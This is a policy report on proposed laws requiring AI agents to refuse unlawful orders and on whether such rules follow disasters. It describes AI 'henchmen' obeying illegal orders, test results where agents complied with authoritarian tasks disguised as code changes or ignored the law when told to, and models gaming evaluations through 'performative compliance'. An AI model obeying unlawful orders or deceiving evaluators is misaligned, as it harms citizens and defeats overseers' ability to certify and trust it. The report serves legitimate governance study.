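# Will laws requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders come only after a disaster?

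## What would a law requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders say?

Under the proposed laws, an AI system would have to refuse an instruction to break the law, even one from the company or government agency running it. Legal scholars have pressed for this rule since 2025, especially for systems that do the work of public officials. The US federal inventory of 13 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The inventory counts AI in general, so it does not show how many of these systems could act on an order.

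A law requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders could come before a disaster or only after one, but nobody can say which without first settling what the law would contain and what counts as a disaster.

A hypothetical prison case shows the gap the rule would fill. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes a state prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the doses. By the time his lawyer can return his call the next day, his eyesight is permanently damaged. He could still sue the warden under US law. The Eighth Amendment forbids deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs, and Section 1983,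 a federal civil rights statute, lets him claim damages. The state would probably pay them on the warden's behalf.

Now suppose that an AI agent runs the prison, sends its orders to the staff through a screen, and does the same thing. Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", and the agent isn't one. The state is immune from suit in the scholars' example, and the pharmacist acted on a note that looked genuine, so the prisoner has nobody to sue. If a human official had told the agent to stop the medicine, the prisoner might have a claim against that official, if he could find out who gave the order. The agent would have broken no legal duty, because it has none. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that telling AIs to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to follow it.

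### Law-following agents and henchmen

The Fordham article defines an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. The agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. The four scholars assume that the agent is loyal, meaning that it consistently follows its principal's instructions for the principal's benefit, and ask how it should behave when following those instructions or serving those interests would involve a crime.

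A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, while an AI henchman breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. A henchman can still be cautious, and the scholars compare it to a drug smuggler who scrupulously keeps to the speed limit. It might also make a better accomplice than most people, because prosecutors cannot offer it a lighter sentence in return for testimony, its principal may be able to erase its memory, and it does not act on impulse. Since every legal constraint puts the principal at some disadvantage, the scholars expect strong demand for henchmen without legal intervention.

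In legal philosophy, Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only as a guide to what will get him punished. H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule and use it to guide their conduct. Governing AI agents on Holmes's model means designing punishments for software, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible ones: disabling or deregistering the agent, confiscating its assets, modifying it or destroying it. All are hard to design well. An agent built on Hart's model would, at least in theory, comply without punishment.

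The scholars think the case is strongest for AI agents that exercise government power. A human official may refuse an unlawful order because she fears a lawsuit or prosecution under a later president, or because she thinks the order is wrong. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and federal law protects civil servants who refuse them, although most civil servants don't know this, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*. Employees also expose wrongdoing. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came to light because employees spoke up. An AI agent optimised for obedience would neither refuse unlawful orders nor report them, so an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of fewer people.

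Legal liability is a poor substitute for such a law. Immunity doctrines shield governments and their officials, employers often pay the damages, and a president can pardon federal crimes. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. They disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few contested that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The participants were not a random sample of legal opinion and generally thought well of the topic, though many of their discussions were about weaknesses in the proposal.

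### Five forms of the mandate

A legislature would first have to choose whether to bind those who develop, possess, deploy or use an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* contains sample clauses for each. A mild one would require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law. A severe one would make anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, if the agent turns out not to be law-following.

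For government, the scholars prefer to test AI agents in advance. An agency could deploy an agent only if the agent reached a minimum score on an evaluation. Agencies need funds from Congress to buy and run AI agents, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would have Congress release the funds only if the agency first demonstrated, by a specified method, that the agents follow the law. They would apply this condition to agents that exercise the most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but not to an agent that writes leaflets for national parks.

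The scholars are much less sure about an approval regime for private companies, because it could stifle innovation and personal liberty. A lighter option is to require developers to disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow, and how reliably the agents follow them in tests.

Liability after the fact is the most familiar form. Congress could let people harmed by the federal government's AI henchmen sue the government, and remove the immunities that would otherwise block their claims. A related bill from June 2026, described by Rep. Hageman's office in *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights, so the duty would stay with the human. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, and Rossini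 (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, both find current liability law inadequate for the conduct of AI agents. Rossini finds it least adequate where the models' developers are concerned.

In the fifth form, Congress could declare void any official action taken by an AI agent, or substantially traceable to one, unless someone had shown before deployment that the agent was law-following. A citizen could then challenge an order without first finding a person to sue. But this would have done little to protect the prisoner's eyesight unless the pharmacist had known that the order was void.

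A ban on certain uses of AI differs from a law requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders, and legislators have so far found such bans easier to propose. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Sen. Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would prohibit the Defense Department from using its AI for domestic mass surveillance and would restrict autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. Such a ban binds officials, but it does not itself make the AI system refuse when an official ignores it, so the breach is discovered afterwards or not at all.

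### Can an agency prove that an agent follows the law?

Proof before deployment requires a test that predicts how the agent will behave in government. Several groups built tests of legal compliance in 2026, and agents did poorly on them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) found that agents given neutral instructions respected websites' prohibitions on automated copying less than 5% of the time. Website terms are very different from criminal law, so this result is weak evidence about murder or fraud, but it does show that agents do not look for legal limits unprompted.

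*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) comes closer to the case of an unlawful order, because some of its simulated users told the agents to disregard the law. Models with openly published weights then chose copyrighted material far more often, while the increase was smaller for companies' closed models. An explicit instruction to comply cut violations sharply in every family of models, but human participants given the same instruction still did better than any model. An agent whose compliance with the law depends this much on the user's wording is a poor safeguard against a user who gives unlawful orders.

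Threatening a penalty may not help. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants inside a company and found that specifying the penalty for a violation could lead a model to treat a legal duty as a calculation that favoured breaking it. Financial incentives and demands from managers also caused large failures of compliance, even when the rule was written into the agent's standing instructions.

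Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* provides the most relevant evidence for government work. In March 2026, Hall gave five leading models 138 requests based on the practices of authoritarian rulers. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When Hall hid the purpose in a codebase and asked for a routine change to the code, all five complied almost every time. One model fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' loyalty without mentioning the database's purpose. Developers have since replaced these models, and an authoritarian request isn't necessarily illegal. Still, bureaucracies mostly give orders as small technical tasks that don't state their larger purpose, and a certificate based on direct requests wouldn't show whether a model refuses those.

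Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a worse possibility, which she calls "performative compliance". Experiments have shown that capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it, so an AI that would obey unlawful orders once deployed could still be certified. She proposes adding monitoring after deployment and limits on what the agent can do. A statute that required only a test score before deployment would include neither.

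### Which laws, how strictly, and on whose reading?

The scholars would start by requiring AI agents to obey a core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law rather than every law, and they are content to leave out jaywalking. This answers the objection that the proposal is too broad to work, but it creates a political fight over which laws to include.

A harder question is how strictly the agent should follow the listed laws. O'Keefe and colleagues note the objection that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits, and that legislators wrote many rules expecting patchy enforcement. The reply is that an agent, like a careful person, should sometimes be free to take an action that may turn out to be illegal. Too much caution can also endanger people, such as soldiers relying on an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful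 target.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. An AI agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them at enormous scale. It could instead predict what a court would decide, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. Relying on courts also concentrates power, since one district judge's ruling might change the conduct of every government AI agent in the country overnight. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

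Hernandez Delgado argues that even if an agent reads the law correctly, following its letter will lead the agent to exploit the wording, while following its spirit requires judging what the law is for, which brings back the contested moral reasoning that the proposal was meant to avoid. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, concedes much of this, acknowledging that clever agents will find gaps in the law and that a law-following agent may use them, because loopholes are legal by definition. He now wants a second safeguard, under which Congress would have to approve each AI system before the executive branch used it in areas such as criminal investigation or domestic intelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, likewise treats lawful orders with intolerable results as a problem that refusing illegal orders does not solve.

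In the United States, the hardest question is whether an AI agent may refuse an order that the President has declared lawful. The President can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the agent may not refuse, an official who wants something illegal done needs only a memorandum from that office, and Lawfare already lists the use of such opinions to immunise dubious actions among the strains on the constitutional system. But if the agent may refuse, software can overrule the President on a point of law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good arguments that Congress may impose the requirement anyway, but they want the argument to be airtight because the Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power. A drafter could reduce the conflict by limiting refusal to orders that a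 court has already held unlawful and to a short list of flagrant crimes, which would make the law weaker but much easier to defend.

The scholars list authoritarian states as a problem but don't solve it. An AI agent that rigorously follows a dictatorship's laws will report dissidents if the law requires it. This is a strong objection to building law-following into every AI system sold worldwide, but a much weaker one to a rule limited to the agents of a constitutional government, since a dictator who wants obedient AI doesn't need an American statute to get it.

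Some participants at the Cambridge workshop also thought that placing duties on the agent would draw attention away from its developers. The scholars answer that developers and principals would have their own duty to make sure the agent follows the law. Others at the workshop thought that an agent could not fairly bear duties without some rights, such as a right of appeal, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this "seems correct". The law already places duties on some entities that lack full legal personhood. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but which a court can fine in their own name.

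### Three provisions that are easy to confuse

This section is about order-refusal rules, which require an AI system to decline orders to act unlawfully, including orders from its operator or a government. Legislatures also write content-refusal rules, which require a system to decline to produce listed kinds of output, such as sexual images of children. These mostly restrain the public. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, set a content standard of this broad type. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes them as requiring providers to show before release that their models uphold "core socialist values". A government can impose such a rule and still be free to give its own AI any order.

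A non-refusal clause, by contrast, is a rule or contract term that forbids an AI system to decline requests on the grounds of its vendor's own policies. A government customer typically obtains one by insisting on "any lawful use" of the product. On paper the clause is compatible with an order-refusal rule, because it covers only lawful uses. In practice that depends on who decides what is lawful. If the customer decides, the system has no grounds to refuse the customer. Hall also presents a democratic argument for the clause, which is that private companies should not dictate to an elected government which of its requests are acceptable.

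### Making the question testable

To test whether order-refusal rules will come only after a disaster, one has to sort rules by what prompted them.

| Type of rule | What prompted it | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | No single event; lawmakers acted before the harm had occurred on any large scale | Against |
| Event-driven | A scandal, near miss or product launch that did not itself cause mass harm | Against |
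| Disaster-driven | Mass death, very large losses, or a grave and widespread violation of rights | For |

The first two rows can be hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues call China's 2023 measures preemptive, which would make them anticipatory. But the measures came within a year of ChatGPT's release, and anyone who thinks the release prompted them should count them as event-driven. This distinction doesn't matter for the claim, because a rule in either row would refute it.

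Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They chose the figures to match the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI. This report's threshold for disaster is slightly stricter on casualties, requiring dozens of deaths, but it can also be met by a grave violation of the rights of very many people, such as the unlawful detention of thousands or the theft of a national election. Without that alternative, the threshold would miss the harms that worry O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, such as tax audits aimed at political opponents or the hacking of citizens' phones, which might kill nobody and cost little.

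A looser threshold would make the claim almost impossible to refute. Suppose publicised AI incidents occur at random, on average once a month, and an analyst counts any incident in the six months before a law's passage as its trigger. The chance of finding one is 1 − e⁻⁶, or about 99.8%, even if lawmakers ignored them all. For disasters that occur on average once in twenty years, the chance is about 2.5%. An incident shortly before a law is therefore almost no evidence of a connection, though a disaster would be some evidence.

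Timing alone is therefore not enough to classify a rule. The sponsors' statements, the text or the debates should tie it to the event, and it helps to know whether the same proposal had stalled beforehand. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that appeared days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident. If the bill became law and the incident proved to have moved Congress, the law would be event-driven unless the damage ran into billions. Only a binding order-refusal rule, adopted before any disaster above the threshold had prompted it, would prove the claim wrong. A law that only lets officials shut a system down would not qualify, because it does not require the system to refuse their orders.

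## How does a disaster turn into a law, and how often does it?

Scholars of regulation commonly assume that new safety laws follow disasters. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called this a "commonplace assertion". They also complained that hardly anyone had examined it, as quoted in *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the closing chapter of a book on oil spills, reactor accidents and financial crashes.

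The assumption mixes up two claims. The first, that safety laws rarely pass without a disaster, is the basis for expecting order-refusal rules only after one. The second is that disasters usually lead to safety laws. People who count on a disaster to bring the rules are relying on this second claim, which has much weaker evidence.

### Problems, solutions and politics

The standard account of how an issue reaches lawmakers comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the three streams of activity he described, which run largely independently of one another. The problem stream contains everything competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about problems from statistics such as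 the crime rate, evaluations of existing programmes, and sudden events. The policy stream contains solutions, which specialists may have worked out years before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream consists of the parties' strength in government, the demands of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

A law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They often start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. O'Keefe and colleagues published sample clauses for order-refusal rules in 2025, so a solution is already available.

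A sudden event helps a law pass by changing who deals with the issue. In many fields, a small group of officials, legislators and companies makes policy with little outside interest. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this a policy monopoly. They found that when an issue gets more attention, most of the new attention is negative, and this breaks down the monopoly. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, adds that an event moves an issue from specialist committees, which handle many matters in parallel, to the main political institutions, which can deal with only a few at a time.

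Interest groups that want change then try to draw more people into the dispute, while those that benefit from the existing policy try to keep the dispute small. Advocates of change argue that the event proves the policy failed, and usually that their own proposal would have prevented or reduced the harm.

Supporters of a new law have to act quickly after a disaster, because public interest fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public goes through a period of "alarmed discovery", gradually realizes what a solution would cost, and then loses interest. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, found a similar decline after five famous environmental disasters, with newspaper coverage returning to its usual level within a couple of years. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident came up 52 times in congressional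 hearings during the Congress sitting at the time, and three times during the Congress that began eight years later.

Opponents of a new law can therefore win by delaying it. But a law passed while public attention is high can remain in force long after that attention fades. DeLeo and colleagues see this as the main difference between Downs's account and Birkland's, since Birkland holds that events can produce lasting changes in institutions and attitudes.

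### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely to cover disasters, a policymaker's personal experience, and the sudden spread of a symbol, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for rising medical costs. In 1997, Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could measure such events. He defined a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates that harm in one place or community of interest, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention one will attract. In his own work, he looked for effects over the two years after an event.

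The conditions help explain why plane crashes become focusing events and car crashes mostly don't, even though flying is safer than driving. A single plane crash kills many people in one place. Rarity also matters because people get used to repeated harm, and Birkland suspects that events that become frequent may stop focusing attention at all.

A near miss can meet Birkland's definition, since revealing a possible harm is enough. His theory therefore gives no reason to think that an order-refusal rule can come only after mass death or enormous losses. A frightening incident in which an AI agent nearly carried out a serious crime for an official could also create an opportunity to pass such a rule, which would then follow an event that was not a disaster.

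However, the abuses that worry advocates of order-refusal rules fit the definition poorly. If a government used an AI agent to aim tax audits at its opponents, officials would know about it long before the public did, possibly years before. The harm would also be spread among people who did not know they shared a grievance. The discovery could be sudden if someone leaked the information. A power failure caused by an AI system would meet all four conditions much more easily, though it might not involve an unlawful order.

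An event can lead to many laws even if it doesn't meet all the conditions. DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with Birkland's definition and found that it was rare and harmful but neither sudden nor confined to one area. Officials also knew of it before the public did. The US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency protocols for testing on 4 January 2020, two days before the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak, and wide coverage began only in February and March. Congress still passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August.

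Those laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. None changed institutions to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues were writing during the crisis and expected deeper reform once it receded, so their count is early. Still, it shows why a tally of laws passed after disasters can mislead. Such a tally can include relief laws, which don't show how often disasters lead to preventive laws, such as one requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders.

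### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Congress had been deadlocked over a law on liability for oil spills since 1975. The *Congressional Quarterly* reported at the time that some frustrated supporters had long predicted it would take a catastrophic spill to break the deadlock. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) attributes the end of the deadlock to public outrage over the highly visible damage.

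Much of the Alaska oil spill's influence came from pictures. Broadcasters could send images of oiled birds and beaches to the rest of the country as events unfolded, and Americans thought of Alaska as unspoiled wilderness. Birkland thinks the same spill in an industrial harbour would have seemed far less shocking, and he doubts the Alaska spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when such images were harder to transmit.

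The Exxon Valdez spill also changed who testified before congressional committees. Environmental groups testified more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking them to the Exxon Valdez.

Equipment failures, design problems and workers' errors led to a partial meltdown of one reactor's core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The accident killed nobody and did no visible damage. The nuclear industry was far readier to discuss it in Congress than the oil industry would later be to discuss the Exxon Valdez spill. Nuclear industry representatives presented the accident as a success, arguing that "defence in depth", meaning several layers of backup safety systems, had worked.

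In polls that Kahn cites, the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after it, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%. But the House of Representatives was reluctant to pass severe measures. It voted 235 to 147 against blocking operating licences for plants in states without an approved evacuation plan, and 254 to 135 against a six-month moratorium on permits to build new plants. It did vote 217 to 161 to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors complied with specific safety rules, and 350 to 10 to spend an extra $5 million on training inspectors. The regulator also tightened its own oversight.

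If Congress reacted the same way to an AI accident whose meaning was disputed, it would be more likely to require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow than to require them to build agents that refuse unlawful orders.

Baumgartner and Jones judged the civilian nuclear option in the United States to be dead "for all practical purposes" by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended the growth of nuclear power there. For years the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, had run policy together with a single joint committee of Congress. By 1974 several committees and a new regulator were taking over, and the public image of nuclear power had changed from cheap and abundant to risky. A policy monopoly like this one can therefore collapse without a disaster, and a later disaster can get the credit for a change that was already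 under way.

The two accidents differed in more than how visible the damage was. Supporters of an oil-spill law already had bills ready in 1989, whereas nuclear policy was already bitterly polarised in 1979. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

### Birkland's doubts about his own theory

Birkland now thinks his original theory was too mechanical. In that theory, roughly, an event does harm, officials investigate, everyone gets a clearer idea of what went wrong, and lawmakers choose from a shorter list of remedies. In 2019 he wrote that an event is not guaranteed to bring a new policy, or any change at all. Events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but he no longer thinks they create new policies by themselves.

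Kingdon had similarly argued that focusing events need "accompaniments", such as an idea already in circulation or a similar event close by in time. In his interviews with transport specialists, every mention of air crashes came in 1979, after a mid-air collision in San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later. DeLeo and colleagues, citing later research on disasters, conclude that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after one-off events.

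Birkland's larger change of mind is about whether attention to an event brings agreement about its causes. He had assumed that it would, but now argues that it can reduce agreement, because everyone with a favoured solution describes the event as proof that their solution is needed. After the Exxon Valdez, people could blame lax regulation of tankers, the crew's inattention that day, or the country's demand for oil, and these diagnoses implied different laws. He expects the number of proposals to jump immediately after an event, then shrink as politicians discover which ones are unconstitutional or lack the votes to pass. He offers these expectations as hypotheses for later research.

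He also suggests that a clear diagnosis may make a law less likely, because compromise needs some vagueness and clarity can lead the defenders of existing policy to resist harder. School shootings in the United States may be an example.

After an AI disaster that began with an unlawful order, lawmakers could blame the official who gave the order, the company that sold the system, the lack of a requirement for human approval, or the agent's obedience. Only blaming the agent's obedience leads directly to a rule requiring AI to refuse such orders. Congress could use the opportunity created by a disaster to pass a different law.

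### Do worse disasters bring more reform?

Case studies can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because scholars tend to write about the disasters people remember. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) instead studied 85 countries that reported to the United Nations on their efforts to reduce disaster risk between 2007 and 2015. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and education, on a scale from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

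For each country, the researchers calculated how much the average score changed from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They compared this change with the natural disasters the country suffered in 2007–2011, measured by their number, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Some countries are used to earthquakes that would traumatise others, so the researchers divided each figure by the country's own long-run average. A value of 2 for deaths would mean that natural disasters killed people at twice the country's usual rate.

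They found no general association between the frequency or severity of disasters and improvement in policy. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. The result held when they changed the length of the long-run average from 10 years to 40, and when they accounted for national income, the type of hazard and each country's starting score.

Individual countries varied widely. In a period that ended with the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima meltdowns, Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times its thirty-year average, yet its policy score did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and its score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest improvement. The largest, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

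Before this study, some researchers expected repeated disasters to teach governments to prepare, while others expected relief and rebuilding to crowd out reform. The results count against the idea that governments learn steadily from repeated disasters. However, Nohrstedt and colleagues warn that the results do not show that relief work held policy back.

The study has limits that matter for AI. Governments scored themselves without outside verification, although the researchers did check the two countries with the largest improvements. Because each score averages 22 activities, a country could pass a strict law on dams and barely change its score. Every country in the sample had suffered at least one disaster, so the study compares worse years with milder ones rather than disaster with no disaster. After an industrial accident, unlike an earthquake, the public can blame a company and demand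 that the government restrain it, which might make a law more likely. The study is good evidence that the scale of a disaster doesn't determine how much reform follows, but it is little help in predicting how Congress would treat an AI company.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, examined three crises with AI in mind and also found that scale alone does not determine how much reform follows. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to sweeping new banking rules. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost around $8 billion worldwide. Britain reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks as a result, but very little international regulation followed. The COVID-19 pandemic caused between 19 and 36 million excess deaths, yet it produced the smallest amount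 of lasting international reform for its size.

The institute's explanation is that the financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, had causes experts understood, and was handled by central banks and finance ministries that already had the power to act. During the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the disease, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. Three crises chosen in hindsight cannot prove this explanation, though they do include failures. Chatham House still believes a significant disruption will probably be needed to break the deadlock over global AI governance. That judgement is about agreements between states, which are harder to reach than a national law on a government's own AI agents.

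### How Congress voted after five disasters

Kahn's study is closer to the case of an AI company, because human error contributed to all five disasters he examined and most involved a firm the public could blame. The five were Three Mile Island; the Exxon Valdez; the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, which became a national emergency in 1978; the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people; and the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl reactor.

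Kahn found that US representatives were, on average, 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side in votes that followed a related disaster than the same representatives were in other environmental votes that year. He studied 380 House votes on the environment between 1973 and 2002, and relied on a campaign group, the League of Conservation Voters, to identify the pro-environment side of each. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of the five disasters and dealt with the same danger.

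The likely reason is that the bills were tougher. Their sponsors voted pro-environment about 73% of the time over the whole period, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn adjusted for the sponsor's record, most of the effect disappeared. Environmentalists in Congress apparently saw an opening, asked for more than usual, and lost some moderates. Kahn said that "environmental disasters polarize the Congress" in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the University of California's announcement of the study.

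The effect varied widely around this average. Representatives were 15 points more likely than usual to take the pro-environment side after Love Canal and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. A comparison over time shows a shift in the same direction as the average. The House voted on limits to the nuclear industry's accident liability in 1975, before either reactor accident, and again in 1987, after both. Twenty-five representatives who had supported raising the limits in 1975 opposed it in 1987, and only five switched the other way. The two proposals were similar but not identical, so some of them may have switched because they disliked the later version.

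As Kahn pointed out, this doesn't mean that the disasters reduced regulation. Congress held many more hearings on each danger, and a less popular bill can still pass. The League's list also leaves out nearly unanimous votes, such as the one on training nuclear inspectors, so it makes Congress look more divided than it was. The House passed its oil-spill bill by 375 to 5 after rejecting or amending various proposals.

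Regulation grew most after Love Canal, which led to a vast federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Kahn attributes this to the country's huge number of contaminated sites, many of them abandoned, which often left the government with no company to fine. He expects regulation to grow least where there are few polluters, as with nuclear plants, or where the threat of fines can change a company's behaviour. AI doesn't fit either description neatly. A few companies build the leading models, but federal agencies alone list thousands of uses of AI.

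After a disaster, hearings and attention would tempt supporters of order-refusal rules to propose the strictest version, such as strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that breaks the law. The voting study suggests that this version could lose votes that a narrower rule for government agents would keep.

### Most laws after disasters, most disasters without laws

Kahn chose five disasters that became national sensations, so his study can't show what share of all industrial disasters produce a law. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they studied cases in which regulation typically did change after a crisis to learn how it changes rather than whether it does. Birkland concedes that scholars of focusing events, who tend to pick fields prone to disaster, may be "selecting our cases on the dependent variable".

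Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. A researcher who starts with famous safety laws and looks for what came before them will find many disasters, but will miss the disasters that led to no law.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a historian follows twenty dangerous technologies in one country for fifty years each. The historian sorts the resulting 1,000 "technology-years" by whether a disaster occurred and whether the country passed a new safety law.

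| | New safety law | No new safety law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| No disaster | 3 | 797 | 800 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Twelve of the fifteen laws followed a disaster, so it is true that most safety laws did (80%). But only 12 of the 200 disasters produced a law, so it is false that most disasters do (6%). Bayes' theorem connects the two figures. The chance of a law given a disaster equals the chance of a disaster given a law, multiplied by the overall chance of a law and divided by the overall chance of a disaster:

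0.80 × 0.015 ÷ 0.20 = 0.06

The chance that the next disaster will bring a law is different from the 80% figure and less than one-thirteenth as large.

A disaster made a new law sixteen times as likely, though the chance was still only 6%. In years without a disaster, the chance was 3 in 800, or about 0.4%.

Balleisen and colleagues name the US programme to reduce acid rain, enacted in 1990, as regulation without a preceding crisis, and suggest Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises without significant regulatory change. Nobody has filled in the whole table for industrial disasters, and the results would depend heavily on which events count as disasters. The database that Nohrstedt and colleagues used includes events that killed as few as ten people or affected a hundred, and it lists 10,976 natural disasters between 1970 and 2011. Only a small share of these can have produced a major law.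 If one counts only disasters as famous as Kahn's five, nearly all of them at least led to votes in Congress. A threshold of dozens of deaths or billions of dollars would fall between these two definitions.

The share of laws that follow disasters also depends on how common disasters are. Suppose the chances of a law stay the same as in the table, at 6% after a disaster and 0.375% in a quiet year, but disasters occur in only 5% of technology-years. Over 1,000 technology-years, the 50 disasters would produce three laws on average, and the 950 quiet years would produce about 3.6. Most laws would then come without a disaster, even though lawmakers respond to disasters as before. With these chances, this happens whenever disasters occur in fewer than one in seventeen technology-years.

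Anyone applying the history of safety laws to AI has to adjust for how often disasters happen. A technology that kills people every few years will accumulate laws that follow deaths, partly because lawmakers have so few years without a disaster in which to act first. If AI disasters turn out to be rare, a larger share of AI laws should come without one. If they are frequent, the record of older technologies will be a better guide, and many more disasters could lead to rules requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders, though most probably won't.

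## Which safety rules came after deaths, and which came before?

Carpenter and Sin studied the link between tragedy and regulation through a single law, the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A useful record needs more cases, including rules passed before a disaster and disasters that led to no law.

The twelve cases below are a deliberate selection, not a random sample. They are well known, mostly American, and come from several industries.

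| Rule | Type | Harm or danger | Delay after the event | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ship-radio laws, July and August 1912; convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | Disaster-driven | Sinking of the Titanic, about 1,500 dead | 3 and 21 months | A weaker US radio law; a British review of lifeboat rules |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | Disaster-driven | Poisonous medicine, more than 100 dead | 8 months | A bill from 1933, without the clause on new drugs |
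| US Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | Disaster-driven | Collision over the Grand Canyon, 128 dead | 26 months | A government study of air traffic control |
| Two conventions on nuclear accidents, September 1986 | Disaster-driven | Chernobyl, about 30 dead within months | 5 months | Non-binding international guidelines |
| US chemical-disclosure law, October 1986 | Disaster-driven | Bhopal, more than 2,000 dead | 22 months | State and city disclosure laws |
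| US mandate for automatic train control, October 2008 | Disaster-driven | Chatsworth collision, 25 dead | 34 days | A recommendation from 1969; a bill in its final stages |
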